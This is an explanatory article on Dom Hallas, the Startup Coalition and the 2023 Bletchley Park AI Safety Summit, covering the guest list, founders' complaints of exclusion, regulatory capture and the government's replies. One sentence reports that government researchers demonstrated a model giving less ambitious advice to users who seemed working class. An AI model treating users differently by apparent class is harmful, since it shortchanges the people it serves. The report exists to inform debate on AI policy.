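# Dom Hallas on the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and the exclusion of startups

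## The summit, its guest list and the lobby group Hallas runs

The British government held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre during the Second World War. The summit had room for about 100 people from governments, companies, academia and civil society groups, and some founders and investors complained that large companies had taken places that should have gone to startups. Dom Hallas, who lobbies for British startups, disagreed. In *Autumn Statement wish list and why UK tech thrives* (2023), a podcast episode from the British technology news site UKTN, he explained why he thought the summit was a success and the balance of attendees was right.

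### Hallas and the Startup Coalition

Hallas is executive director of the Startup Coalition, which lobbies ministers, Parliament and regulators on behalf of technology startups, meaning young companies seeking fast growth, and scaleups, which have already grown substantially. Neither term indicates whether a company makes AI models or how powerful they are.

Hallas told the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications in May 2018 that he had taken the job that January, after working on diplomatic strategy at the Department for Exiting the European Union (*The internet*, 2018). The group was then called Coadec, short for Coalition for a Digital Economy. Mike Butcher of the news site TechCrunch and Jeff Lynn of the crowdfunding platform Seedrs had founded it in 2010. It became the Startup Coalition on 12 June 2023, at an event with the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, according to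 FinTech Alliance's *Coadec rebrands as the Startup Coalition* (2023). City A.M.'s *Coadec follows Silicon Valley Bank UK and goes for a new look* reported that the rebrand came with new staff, including a head of tech regulation who would focus mainly on AI.

Around the time of the summit, the Startup Coalition put its network at over 2,500 startups and investors. In a later submission to the competition regulator, the Startup Coalition (2026) counted more than 4,000 startups in its community and said the "average" British one was in business software. Hallas's example to the Lords in 2018 was an online greeting-card maker in Leeds. Companies like these are far from training the largest AI models, and their interests do not always conflict with those of big technology firms, because they are customers as well as rivals. The coalition credited cloud computing with driving Britain's startup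 boom and opposed any limit on the discounts and free credits that cloud providers offer young companies. In 2026 it was more critical, complaining that some large firms' bundling of products shut startups out of markets. Hallas had raised a related worry in 2018, when he told the Lords that the biggest platforms would cope best with heavier legal liability because they had "armies of lawyers".

The public information on who pays for this work is old. In September 2014, FinSMEs' *Startup Manifesto Launches in the UK* named four sponsors of Coadec: Google, the software company Intuit, the startup workspace TechHub and a firm called iHorizon. Google later had a place at Bletchley Park, but the 2014 list does not show who funded Coadec in 2023.

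Its access to government is much better documented. Hallas sits on the Digital Economy Council, a committee of outside members that advises ministers on technology policy. The UK government's *Digital Economy Council*, an undated membership list, lists him alongside Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Darktrace and techUK, a trade association for technology companies of every size. London Tech Week's *Dom Hallas*, a speaker's biography, says he also sits on a government trade advisory group. Hallas told the Lords in 2018 that Coadec had started as "a real outsider voice" and had since moved close to the centre. In March 2023 it helped persuade the government to step in when the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to startups, was failing. The group still had access to ministers after the Conservatives left government. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found that techUK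 and the Startup Coalition had 24 meetings with ministers between them in the second half of 2024, compared with a combined 90 for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, had links to Coadec, the lobby group Hallas runs. He had backed its manifesto in 2014, and he was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, a firm that finds would-be founders and helps them build companies. Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer, Tom Shinner, was on the steering board that Coadec announced in June 2023. Such overlaps are common in British technology, and they do not show that Clifford and Hallas ever discussed the invitations. They are still relevant to Hallas's approval of the guest list, because they connect him to the people who drew it up.

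### Why Sunak called the summit, and what it was about

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, on the eve of talks with President Biden (Hughes, 2023, *Sunak announces UK will host AI summit ahead of talks with Biden*). Its stated aim was to get countries, leading technology companies and researchers to agree on safety measures for "the most significant risks from AI" (UK government, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*).

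Sunak gave his reasons for the summit five days later, in a speech to technology companies on the day Coadec changed its name. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said that the pioneers of AI were themselves warning of dangers, some of them extreme, and that countries needed to meet over AI, as they do over climate change, because the technology crosses borders. He also said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation" and the best country in the world in which to start and grow a technology business. A founder in the hall could reasonably have expected the summit to serve both aims.

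Clifford explained the summit's timing to MPs a week after it took place, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford expected the models due in 2024 to have received 10 to 100 times that investment. Greater investment had so far produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a particular model would be able to do. The government therefore wanted governments and developers to be talking before the next models came out.

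That concern shaped the agenda. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, a short guide published in September, centred the meeting on "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that can handle many different kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities" of the best models then available. The definition sets no figure for cost, size or computing power, and the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. It also takes no account of a developer's age or headcount, so a two-person company with a frontier model would have qualified, but a company of any size that only used somebody else's model would not.

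Officials picked out two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a biological attack or cyberattack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting as humans intend. They also allowed the summit to cover a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. They considered misinformation, bias and job losses from automation better handled by bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and through Britain's own plans for AI regulation.

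The line was less strict in practice. Clifford told the MPs that one set of roundtables covered the risks of building AI into society, including bias and election interference. Government researchers showed one group of guests a model that gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class.

Four of the summit's five objectives concerned the risks of frontier AI and how countries, companies and researchers should respond to them. The fifth was to showcase the good that safe AI could do. The Startup Coalition describes its own priorities as access to finance, immigration and skills, and technology regulation. Of these, only regulation had much to do with the agenda, and mainly for companies developing the most advanced models. A startup that sold a recruitment tool running on OpenAI's model had little direct stake in the main sessions, although rules for that model might eventually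 affect the model's price or availability.

### Who was on the list

The guide set the limit at around 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused. Viscount Camrose, a minister responsible for AI policy, called the lack of space a "downside of Bletchley Park" but thought it imposed some discipline on the guest list and the agenda, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees*. Clifford divided the places roughly between cabinet ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported. Many startups and investors had asked to come, but Clifford reserved the corporate places for companies "building the most powerful models", which he defended as a way to scrutinise them.

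The government arranged four official events for everyone else in October, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society, and promised to feed the results into its planning. The techUK event, on 17 October, was the one for the technology industry. There were also question-and-answer sessions on social media.

On 31 October, the day before the summit opened, the government published its list of confirmed organisations, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It has 120 entries:

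| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 |
| Foreign governments | 27 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 |

The total counts organisations, not seats, and some of them overlap, such as the University of Oxford and its Blavatnik School of Government. It therefore does not show whether the government exceeded its limit, or by how much.

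UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* gives the most useful breakdown of the industry group. Of the 40 organisations, 20 had their headquarters in the United States. UKTN classed 34 of the 40 as technology companies, and the other six included trade bodies such as techUK. Of the 34 companies, 18 were large established firms, including Darktrace, Google and Meta, and 16 were startups or scaleups.

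So startups in the broad sense made up nearly half of the technology companies on the list. UKTN added that the 16 leaned towards older and larger firms. That is probably true of the group, though one of UKTN's two examples, the German defence company Helsing, was founded only in 2021. The other was Faculty, a London AI company founded in 2014. The 16 also included two other British companies, Graphcore, which designs chips for AI, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. Both were already "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. Small and early-stage companies, which make up most of those the Startup Coalition represents, were missing.

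The figures give only limited support to the charge that big companies dominated the summit. Established technology firms held 18 of the 120 entries, only slightly more than startups. American dominance of the industry places is easier to demonstrate. A count of names does not measure influence, however, since Google's representative and the head of a ten-person company each count once.

The government did not keep strictly to Clifford's rule either. Graphcore makes chips, Darktrace sells cybersecurity and Helsing works for armed forces. None of them was known for building the most powerful general-purpose models. Having made these exceptions, the organisers could have made a few more for smaller companies, though they would still have had to choose a handful from thousands.

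The guest list includes TechUK but not the Startup Coalition, under either its new name or its old one. TechUK's deputy chief executive had told the Lords in 2018 that it represented about 950 companies, from the largest multinationals to small British firms, so small companies had a representative at Bletchley Park but shared it with the largest ones. Hallas was defending a guest list that left out his own organisation. This is some evidence of his sincerity, to be considered alongside his ties to the organisers.

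### The nine companies of the second day

Being on the published list did not get a company into every session. The first day had broad attendance, but Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the second had "a separate invite list" and split into two meetings. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, led a meeting of ministers from all the attending countries, including China. Sunak chaired a smaller group of allied governments and AI developers, which discussed letting governments test new models before release.

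Clifford's team invited nine developers to that smaller meeting. Seven were the companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House earlier in 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other two were the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The official record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten names because it counts Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind separately.

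Several of the nine were startups by any ordinary definition. Mistral and xAI were founded in 2023, and The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described xAI as Musk's "new start-up". Inflection AI dated from 2022 and Anthropic from 2021. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was older but still far younger than Microsoft or Amazon. Clifford wanted Mistral there partly because it favoured open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. The guests disagreed about whether such models were safe to release.

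The barrier to the summit's most exclusive session was therefore the cost of working at the frontier, not a company's age. Clifford told the MPs that very few companies had the capital, talent and data to train models on that scale, and he described Mistral as a new company that had "raised a lot of capital". No independent British company was among the nine. The nearest was Google DeepMind, which began as a London startup and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

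## What Hallas said about the summit and AI safety

Hallas made his best-documented comment on the summit before it began, when his group, the Startup Coalition, was launching *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap* with the think tank Onward and the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation. The report made 13 recommendations. In a launch statement on the institute's website, Hallas called the government's work on AI safety, and the summit in particular, "vital". He added that his group wanted to highlight other problems facing the AI "ecosystem", the industry's word for startups and the investors, staff and suppliers they depend on. He said Britain should "not just have the safest AI ecosystem but the best one too".

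Startup Coalition's invitation, *AI Report Launch*, dates the launch to Thursday 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. The government did not publish the guest list until 31 October, so Hallas was praising the plan for a summit on AI safety, not the final choice of guests. The limit of about 100 places, however, had been public since September.

### What the founders reported

The three organisations called their partnership the AI Project. They spent three months talking to founders in group discussions, individual interviews and "policy dinners", according to the executive summary of Startup Coalition's *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap* (2023). The Tony Blair Institute put the number of founders at over 50. The invitation's figure was "over 50 founders and ecosystem leaders", so the number of founders may have been a little lower.

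Either way, the project heard from at most about 3% of Britain's AI startups, since the Tony Blair Institute counted more than 1,700 of them in its commentary for the launch, *The UK Must Embrace AI to Build the Giants of Tomorrow’s Global* (2023). Such conversations are a good way to learn what founders find difficult, but they are weaker evidence about what the government should do, because founders talking to a lobby group are unlikely to argue against easier funding.

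The founders described four obstacles: limited access to capital, talent and compute (the computing power to train and run AI models), and unclear regulation. Yet the industry was growing quickly. By the institute's count, there had been only 200 AI startups ten years earlier, and the sector now employed almost 38,000 people. The institute was concerned that other countries were doing better. It cited Mistral in Paris, which had just raised $113 million in Europe's largest ever seed round (the first substantial investment in a new company). A week later, Mistral attended Sunak's meeting with AI developers.

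The institute also said that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. This figure does not measure what Britain would lose if its own AI startups did badly, because a British hospital or bank that works faster with an American model also adds to the economy.

### Money and people

Raising money was the founders' biggest worry. The project's best-known proposal for addressing it was to renew the Enterprise Investment Scheme, whose main tax relief was due to end in 2025. The scheme lets people who buy new shares in a qualifying young company take 30% of the price off their income tax, so a £10,000 investment costs them £7,000. Any profit is normally free of capital gains tax after three years. The state in effect bears part of the loss if the company fails, which makes investors more willing to take the risk. Some of the relief goes to people who would have bought the shares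 anyway.

The project also wanted HMRC, the tax authority, to have more capacity to deal with the scheme's paperwork. It wanted a review of the scheme's Financial Health Requirement too, which excludes companies in financial difficulty. A promising AI company can spend heavily for years before it sells much, so on paper it may look as if it is failing.

None of this would have paid for a frontier model. At the time, a company could raise at most £12 million over its lifetime through the scheme and its sister schemes, or £20 million if it counted as "knowledge-intensive", and training GPT-4 had cost far more than that. The project's proposal to go further with the Mansion House Compact had more potential to raise large sums. Under that July 2023 agreement, large pension providers aimed to put at least 5% of their default funds into unlisted companies by 2030. The remaining investment proposal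 was to merge the tax credits for research into one scheme, with relief of 20%, or 33% for companies working on especially difficult science and engineering.

The main proposal on talent was to widen the High Potential Individual visa. This visa admits recent graduates of leading foreign universities for two years, or three if they have a doctorate, without a job offer. It suits startups because they can hire these graduates without first becoming licensed sponsors of foreign workers. But a gifted programmer whose university is not on the government's list does not qualify. The project suggested special categories for AI and startup workers, or selection by entrepreneurial potential.

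Officials would find it hard to judge potential, however. Simpson's *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap*, a law firm's summary that shares the report's title, also lists a recommendation to simplify or clarify two existing visas that rely on endorsement by outside bodies. A new test of entrepreneurial promise could easily be as complicated or unclear. Founders also said they lost people because of the salaries American companies offered, which a visa would not change.

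The project proposed two further measures on talent. The first was an agreement with the United States to let young people from each country work in the other. The second was to simplify negotiations between universities and spinouts, the companies that academics form around their research, and to create a two-tier system for the shares that universities take.

### Compute

Startups wanted computing power that was cheap and available at short notice. Most of the chips that provide it are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do the many parallel calculations AI models require. The Tony Blair Institute reported an eight-month backlog at Nvidia, the main supplier.

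The project proposed what it called a menu of measures: the government would buy more GPUs, arrange access to private cloud capacity, and let startups use the National AI Research Resource, a public computing facility then in preparation. Startups using the facility would not have to rent all their chips at market prices. But they would have to queue with university researchers, so opening the facility to them would help little unless the government also bought more chips.

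It is less clear how many startups needed this. Simpson notes that many British AI startups had chosen to build on existing systems, by renting cloud computing or sending requests to another company's model. Their costs depend on what those suppliers charge. The project cited government research showing that Britain fell from third in the world for compute capacity in 2005 to tenth in 2022, but a national ranking does not show what a small company pays for cloud services.

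The private options also make it harder to see this as startups against big technology firms, because the coalition was asking for help that would partly come through the companies whose presence at the summit annoyed other founders. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the government to work with "the cloud giants", and the largest of these, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all had places at Bletchley Park.

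For the longer term, the project proposed funding alternatives to today's chips. It recommended programmes to help new kinds of computing, including quantum technologies, move from the laboratory to the market, and more money for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. The reasoning was that Britain was unlikely to overtake Nvidia at making GPUs but might get ahead in whatever came next. The research might not succeed, and it would not help founders who needed chips in 2023.

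### Regulation and frontier models

The coalition supported the plan for regulating AI that the government had proposed in a white paper on 29 March 2023. *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (Nuthi, 2023) explained that the plan was to match the rules to the risks of AI in each sector, without focusing on new legislation in the short term. Kir Nuthi wrote the overview at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and was the Startup Coalition's head of tech regulation by October. Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply the rules, according to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem*. The medical devices regulator would thus oversee a tool that reads medical scans, whatever model it ran on.

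Founders liked this approach but worried about what the new attention to safety would do to it. Simpson reports that they feared over-regulation would "stifle the sector". They also feared that a strong demand for explainability, the ability to understand how a model reached its answer, would force them to use simpler and less accurate models. According to the Startup Coalition's executive summary, some also worried that too much government focus on safety could in the long run make it harder to attract talent to Britain.

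Four of the 13 recommendations dealt with regulation. The project wanted:

- more capacity for the sector regulators, as quickly as possible;
- guidance on how existing law applies to AI, including copyright, competition and the liability of online intermediaries;
- work with like-minded countries after the summit to bring their rules closer together;
- faster progress on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision, including one sandbox shared by several regulators.

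These requests can be compatible because guidance could reduce legal uncertainty without adding duties. For example, a startup that does not know whether it may train a model on copyrighted text has a problem even without a new law. The white paper allowed 12 months for its main steps, but the founders thought this was too slow and expected delays.

The 13 recommendations, as Simpson lists them, barely cover frontier models. None deals with whether governments should test such models before release, or who should be allowed to build them. The closest is the request for international convergence, which would let a startup sell in several countries under similar rules. The summit did produce a broad agreement, though it fell far short of common rules for companies selling software. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a declaration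 in which the attending countries recognised AI's opportunities and risks and the need to act together on frontier AI safety.

The Tony Blair Institute was more explicit. It called the government's focus on frontier risk "narrow and specific" but necessary, and said this work should not lead to overregulation or neglect of other areas. Hallas may well have agreed, but these comments are the institute's.

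Most startups in the coalition's network could benefit from investment relief and visas without ever building a dangerous model. But if that support helped a British startup raise as much money as Mistral and train a frontier model, the summit's organisers would want to scrutinise that company too. "The safest" and "the best" could then conflict, since a test that delays a release would hurt a young company more than it would hurt Google. Neither Hallas's statement nor the list of recommendations covers which should come first.

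### Which criticism Hallas shared

Hallas shared only some of the concerns of the summit's critics. He called the safety work vital and did not suggest replacing the summit's agenda, whereas some critics objected that frontier risk was the wrong subject. Natalie Cramp, who ran the data company Profusion, feared that "headline-grabbing existential threats" would crowd out more ordinary problems that could already do a lot of damage, according to The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023).

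Hallas accepted AI safety as the summit's subject but argued that government policy as a whole was too narrow. He wanted ministers to deal with capital, talent, compute and regulation as well as safety, but he did not think less of the summit because of the government's other work. Ekaterina Almasque of the investment firm OpenOcean also wanted more done for startups, but went further. She told The Next Web that the summit was likely to concentrate on long-term risks and do far less about the industry's immediate needs.

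The third complaint was about who would attend. In September, *What do startups want from the AI Safety Summit?* (Alvarez Pineiro, 2023) had reported founders' requests to be included. Two days before the Roadmap's launch, UKTN published *Leaving out startups will undermine AI Safety Summit* (2023). Hallas is not known to have complained about the guest list in 2023. His launch statement does not mention it, and on UKTN's podcast after the summit he defended the balance of attendees.

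At the launch, his colleague Nuthi said more bluntly that the government had to get the fundamentals right "alongside" its safety work, or "we don't stand a chance" of helping AI businesses in Britain. Nuthi was still arguing for doing both, but put more emphasis than Hallas on the harm of neglecting startups, and was closer to the mood of the founders the project had interviewed. Allan Nixon of the think tank Onward also wanted Britain to lead on both safety and the benefits of AI.

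It is hard to tell how much Hallas meant by "vital". He was a lobbyist about to present the government with 13 requests, so he had good reason to begin with praise, and he did not say which dangers of frontier AI he took seriously or what he would do about them. He repeated his support on the podcast after the summit, which makes the praise look less like a courtesy. But the episode's title mentioned a wish list for the Autumn Statement, the government's coming announcement on tax and spending, so he probably still had requests to make. Supporting the summit also carried little risk for his members. Hardly any of them built the models it was about, and they had much more to fear from safety rules that extended to companies that didn't.

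## The complaint that startups were shut out, and the government's answer

Founders and investors who criticised the guest list also worried that safety rules might reach companies far from the frontier. Unlike Hallas, they thought the guest list made this more likely, and they wanted startups at Bletchley Park while governments were still deciding what to regulate.

### The founders' case

Christopher Brennan, co-founder of the AI startup Overtone, made the fullest case four months before the summit. In *If Sunak wants the UK to lead on AI*, Brennan (2023) argued that startups would create most of the value from language models by trying them on new problems in fields such as medicine and media, while large companies would mainly use them to support their existing businesses. He also thought the large developers' lead was fragile. A Google researcher had written in a leaked memo that neither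 Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors, because open-source models were improving quickly.

Brennan wanted regulators to separate AI that could do large-scale harm from other AI and set different rules for each. He thought they could not do this well unless small companies took part in the discussions to explain how the rules would affect them.

Brennan's forecast about value may be right, but it does not show who should attend a meeting about danger. A startup with an excellent medical product may know nothing about whether the model it is built on could help someone make a weapon. His argument about tiers is stronger because it concerns information that officials need. But he was writing two months before the government centred the summit on frontier AI in its guide, and he expected a broader discussion of AI rules.

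After the government had narrowed the summit's subject, Ekaterina Almasque, the OpenOcean investor, made a similar argument. She told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that without prominent startups the summit could take decisions without critical input from people "at the frontlines". She said that regulating AI in a way that helped innovation would also take bigger research budgets, state investment funds and more talent for startups, and that governments could not get these right without startups present. Hallas listed similar priorities, but he did not use them to argue for changing the guest list.

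Victor Botev, chief technology officer of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that small firms and open-source developers often pioneered new ideas, "yet their voices on regulation go unheard". Hector Zenil, founder of the healthcare startup Oxford Immune Algorithmics, suspected that chief executives with a stake in large language models had influenced the choice of subject. He feared that the resulting rules would be a poor fit for other kinds of AI.

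Civil society groups had a separate complaint. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. Their examples included people losing their jobs because of an algorithm. The signatories mainly asked for seats for workers and the public. One sentence of their letter mentions small businesses being "squeezed out", but some of the companies the signatories wanted to restrain could well have been startups.

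### How regulatory capture could happen

Many of these complaints stemmed from a fear of regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Alex Davies-Jones, then a Labour shadow minister, had warned in July that "the big players" would dictate regulations in their own favour, according to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*. James Clough, co-founder of the legal AI company Robin AI, told Alvarez Pineiro that many people saw AI safety regulation as "a cynical ploy" by large firms. He thought including younger companies would help prevent both capture and the suspicion of it, which could weaken support for safety rules that were needed.

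Capture does not require a ploy, though. In the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), the Communications and Digital Committee explained that it can come from lobbying, but also from officials who lack technical knowledge and rely on a few companies for advice. Applied to the summit, the argument has four steps:

1. Officials know less about the most advanced models than the companies that build them, so they turn to those companies for help.
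2. The companies describe the problem as it looks from their own work, with the emphasis on very powerful models falling into the wrong hands.
3. Governments adopt rules to match, such as licences, long tests before release or limits on open-source models.
4. Large companies can afford these rules and many small ones cannot. Some competitors give up, and officials depend even more on the companies that are left.

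The fourth step follows because a fixed compliance cost is a bigger burden for a small company. Suppose a licence costs £2 million a year in lawyers, staff and testing. Microsoft could easily afford that, but a startup that had raised £3 million would spend all of it on the licence in 18 months.

A duty to withdraw dangerous models would be a further problem for open-source developers. They could not fully comply, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A company like OpenAI, which runs its models on its own servers, could switch them off.

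Nathan Benaich, founder of the investment firm Air Street Capital, told Sifted (*The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes*, 2023) that the summit's "narrow focus on extreme risk" did not reflect the balance of opinion among AI specialists. He warned that alarmism, even if sincere, could end up "handing the future over to a small number of large companies". He was objecting to the summit's subject, so inviting a few more startups would not have met his concern.

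His firm had set out its reasoning before the summit in its publication, Air Street Press. It cited the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as a warning, arguing that large technology companies had welcomed it and that it had strengthened their position. The firm also criticised the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the biggest developers had launched in July 2023. Members had to have deployed a frontier model and shown commitment to safety, and the Forum itself defined both "frontier" and "safety". Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* added that companies competing against open-source models had an obvious reason to support government licensing.

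Air Street invests in AI companies and acknowledged that this shaped its view. It praised the British government's plan to rely on existing regulators, and it welcomed Sunak's agreement with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for early access to their models, which had required no legislation. It worried that the government might change course, but it did not accuse the government of having been captured.

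By the time of the summit, there was good evidence for the first two steps of the argument but not for the third. Britain had no licensing scheme for AI models, and that November's King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. Sunak had said in October that Britain would not rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

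The capture argument explains why a large company might favour a rule, but it does not show that the rule is bad, which its supporters tended to overlook. If a future model could help someone carry out a biological attack, restricting its release might be right even though Google would benefit. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the summit, likewise argued that not every safety rule was regulatory capture, and pointed out that some of the big companies' challengers were asking for government intervention too.

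### Clifford's answer

Matt Clifford replied to the critics on X in early October. Tech Monitor quoted him as saying that there was "no more vocal champion for startups than me", and as an investor in startups he had little reason to want them regulated out of business. But he had kept the company places for frontier developers because the summit was about frontier risk. He denied that he was letting large firms "pull up the drawbridge" behind them, saying that companies with potentially dangerous systems would face more scrutiny, while those with a narrower focus would be "free to innovate".

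Clifford developed the argument a week after the summit, when Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether safety checks might become so expensive that only big developers could survive. He called this "a huge risk" and said it was the reason for dealing with safety at "the model layer". The developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model also pays to make it safe, and smaller companies can then build products on it without repeating the work. He rejected the charge of regulatory capture on the same grounds, since the government was asking very large companies, not small ones, for access to their models.

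Clifford and the founders therefore shared much the same fear. They disagreed about whether singling out the most powerful models would protect small companies or whether the scope would gradually widen towards them.

The make-up of the British industry supports Clifford. The House of Lords committee said Britain had around 3,170 AI companies, 88% of them small or micro businesses, and thought only a small proportion were likely to be building large language models. Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty, which did have a place at the summit, told Sifted that models costing hundreds of millions of pounds were "not the preserve of startups". He did not expect the new safety institutes to affect smaller businesses directly.

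The distinction is harder to make for open-source models. Clifford told the MPs that a company can "fine-tune" an existing model, meaning train it further on specialised data, for example in biology. Most fine-tuning is harmless, but some could create dangers that the original developer never tested for. Regulators would then have to either ignore the altered model or examine the company that altered it, which might be very small. Clifford's principle is sound for a startup that pays to use OpenAI's model, but less reassuring for the open-source developers Botev had in mind.

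### The venue and the events outside it

Viscount Camrose gave a more practical explanation, which was that Bletchley Park was too small. But the government had chosen the building, which he called "enormously important symbolically" in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023). A bigger venue could have held more startups, but it might also have made the discussion worse. One expert told the Science Media Centre that the limit of 100 was wise because it would keep the conversation productive.

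The UK government also consulted people who could not attend. It counted 24 events before the summit, including work with Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs, and discussions with venture capital firms. At the techUK meeting, more than 100 business leaders spent two hours with Clifford, Camrose and Donelan. The AI Fringe, an unofficial programme separate from the summit, brought together industry, academics and civil society groups in London and elsewhere.

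Officials did hear the founders' main argument. In their account of the 24 events, they noted a warning that complex rules and compliance costs could favour "tech giants over startups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises), and that Britain could become a place of regulatory capture. They cautioned that some of the views might have come from a single participant, so the account does not show how widespread the concern was. It also does not show whether ministers agreed.

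The government published its programme for the first day of the summit on 16 October, the day before the techUK meeting. The business leaders could still influence what ministers said at the summit, but it was late to change the topics.

Camrose discussed the guest list again on 28 November, when a Lords committee asked him how he would avoid regulatory capture. According to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said the government would not have done a good job if the companies that succeeded in AI were just the ones that had succeeded before. He said larger companies had predominated at Bletchley Park "purely" because they were closest to producing frontier models. "Purely" was too strong, since the government had also invited companies such as Darktrace and Helsing. He wanted to help smaller companies through better skills, access to compute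 and public trust in AI.

These measures might help startups compete, but they would not stop officials from relying too heavily on large companies for advice. The committee noticed that Camrose had not suggested any new safeguards. In February 2024 it called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and recommended that the technology department measure how its policies affected competition and have outsiders challenge those policies. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, was still criticising the lack of action after the government replied, Computer Weekly reported.

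### Present and long-term risks

Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technologies, gave evidence to the MPs alongside Clifford. He thought reports before the summit had exaggerated the opposition between long-term and short-term risks, because models were developing so quickly that some supposedly distant dangers might not be distant. He also called the contrast between civil society groups that cared about present harms and companies that cared about existential ones "massively oversold". He said that companies also worked on bias, and that the civil society groups at the summit varied.

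The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the first day's roundtables, gives him some support. Participants in the roundtable on risks to society discussed threats to democracy, civil rights and equality, so the agenda covered more than the killer machines some critics expected.

This answered Natalie Cramp and others who thought the summit would neglect present harms, but Almasque and Botev could accept everything Mian said and still ask why there were so few small companies.

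### Who decided what the summit was about

Clifford's defence is strongest if the government chose the subject first and then invited the companies it concerned. Publicly, that is broadly what happened. The government published its definition of frontier AI in September, and countries, not companies, signed the summit's declaration.

But the subject was less settled than this suggests. Clifford told the MPs that the meaning of frontier AI had been "a contentious issue" before the summit process began, and the government said it had engaged "extensively with frontier AI companies" during the preparations. Those companies had more opportunity to influence the definition than a startup that met ministers once, in a room with 100 other people, though none of this shows that the companies wrote it.

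One roundtable's brief also included licensing and policy on open-source AI. In another, participants were particularly concerned about open models because nobody can withdraw them after release, although they also wanted an open discussion of the benefits. Restrictions in these areas would affect many developers who had never trained a frontier model.

The summit's narrow subject therefore justified giving most of the places for companies to frontier developers, but it was a weaker reason for leaving out small companies that the possible remedies would affect. A meeting about airliner safety needs Boeing and Airbus, but if it moves on to who may repair the planes, independent repair shops also have a good claim to attend.

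Some of the critics' arguments were heard inside the summit. On the second day, Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told government leaders and company executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, pointed to control over data, chips and cloud computing, as a startup founder might have done. But she also said that people representing the public should lead the discussion, rather than private interests with a stake in the outcome. Startups are private interests too, so her proposal would not necessarily have given them more influence.

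### Whether Mistral could speak for startups

Mistral and xAI attended the second day, so the simplest version of the complaint, that the government shut out startups as such, is false. Open-source developers also had allies at the summit, since Mistral, Meta and Stability AI had all released open models. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, publicly supported the summit, and one of the company's representatives had earlier urged the Lords committee to make "open innovation and competition in AI" an explicit goal of government policy.

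Mistral's interests were still very different from those of most startups. Suppose a small company sells a recruitment tool that runs on somebody else's model, and the tool turns out to discriminate against women. The company will want the model's developer to share the blame and disclose how it trained the model. The developer, whether it is Mistral or OpenAI, will want to disclose little and leave the responsibility with its customer.

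Mian recognised the problem in his evidence to the MPs. He said that if a small business knows too little about the model it is using, liability "can end up in the wrong place", and that the business can struggle to get the information it needs because it is smaller and has less financial power. He expected contracts and testing of the underlying models to deal with most of this. A few founders who had tried to negotiate such a contract could have told the summit whether this worked in practice.

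A researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* said that startups and smaller businesses had been excluded from detailed discussions of the framework for AI. This goes too far for startups in general, but it fairly describes the position of small companies that build on other people's models.

Inviting five or ten of them would have been feasible and would have eased the suspicion that worried Clough. It would probably have done less to prevent capture, because large developers talk to officials all year and the summit lasted two days. The government's decision to hire its own AI researchers was more relevant to capture. Mian told the MPs that the government did not want to rely on companies "marking their own homework". Officials who can test a model themselves have less need to take its developer's word for what is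 dangerous.

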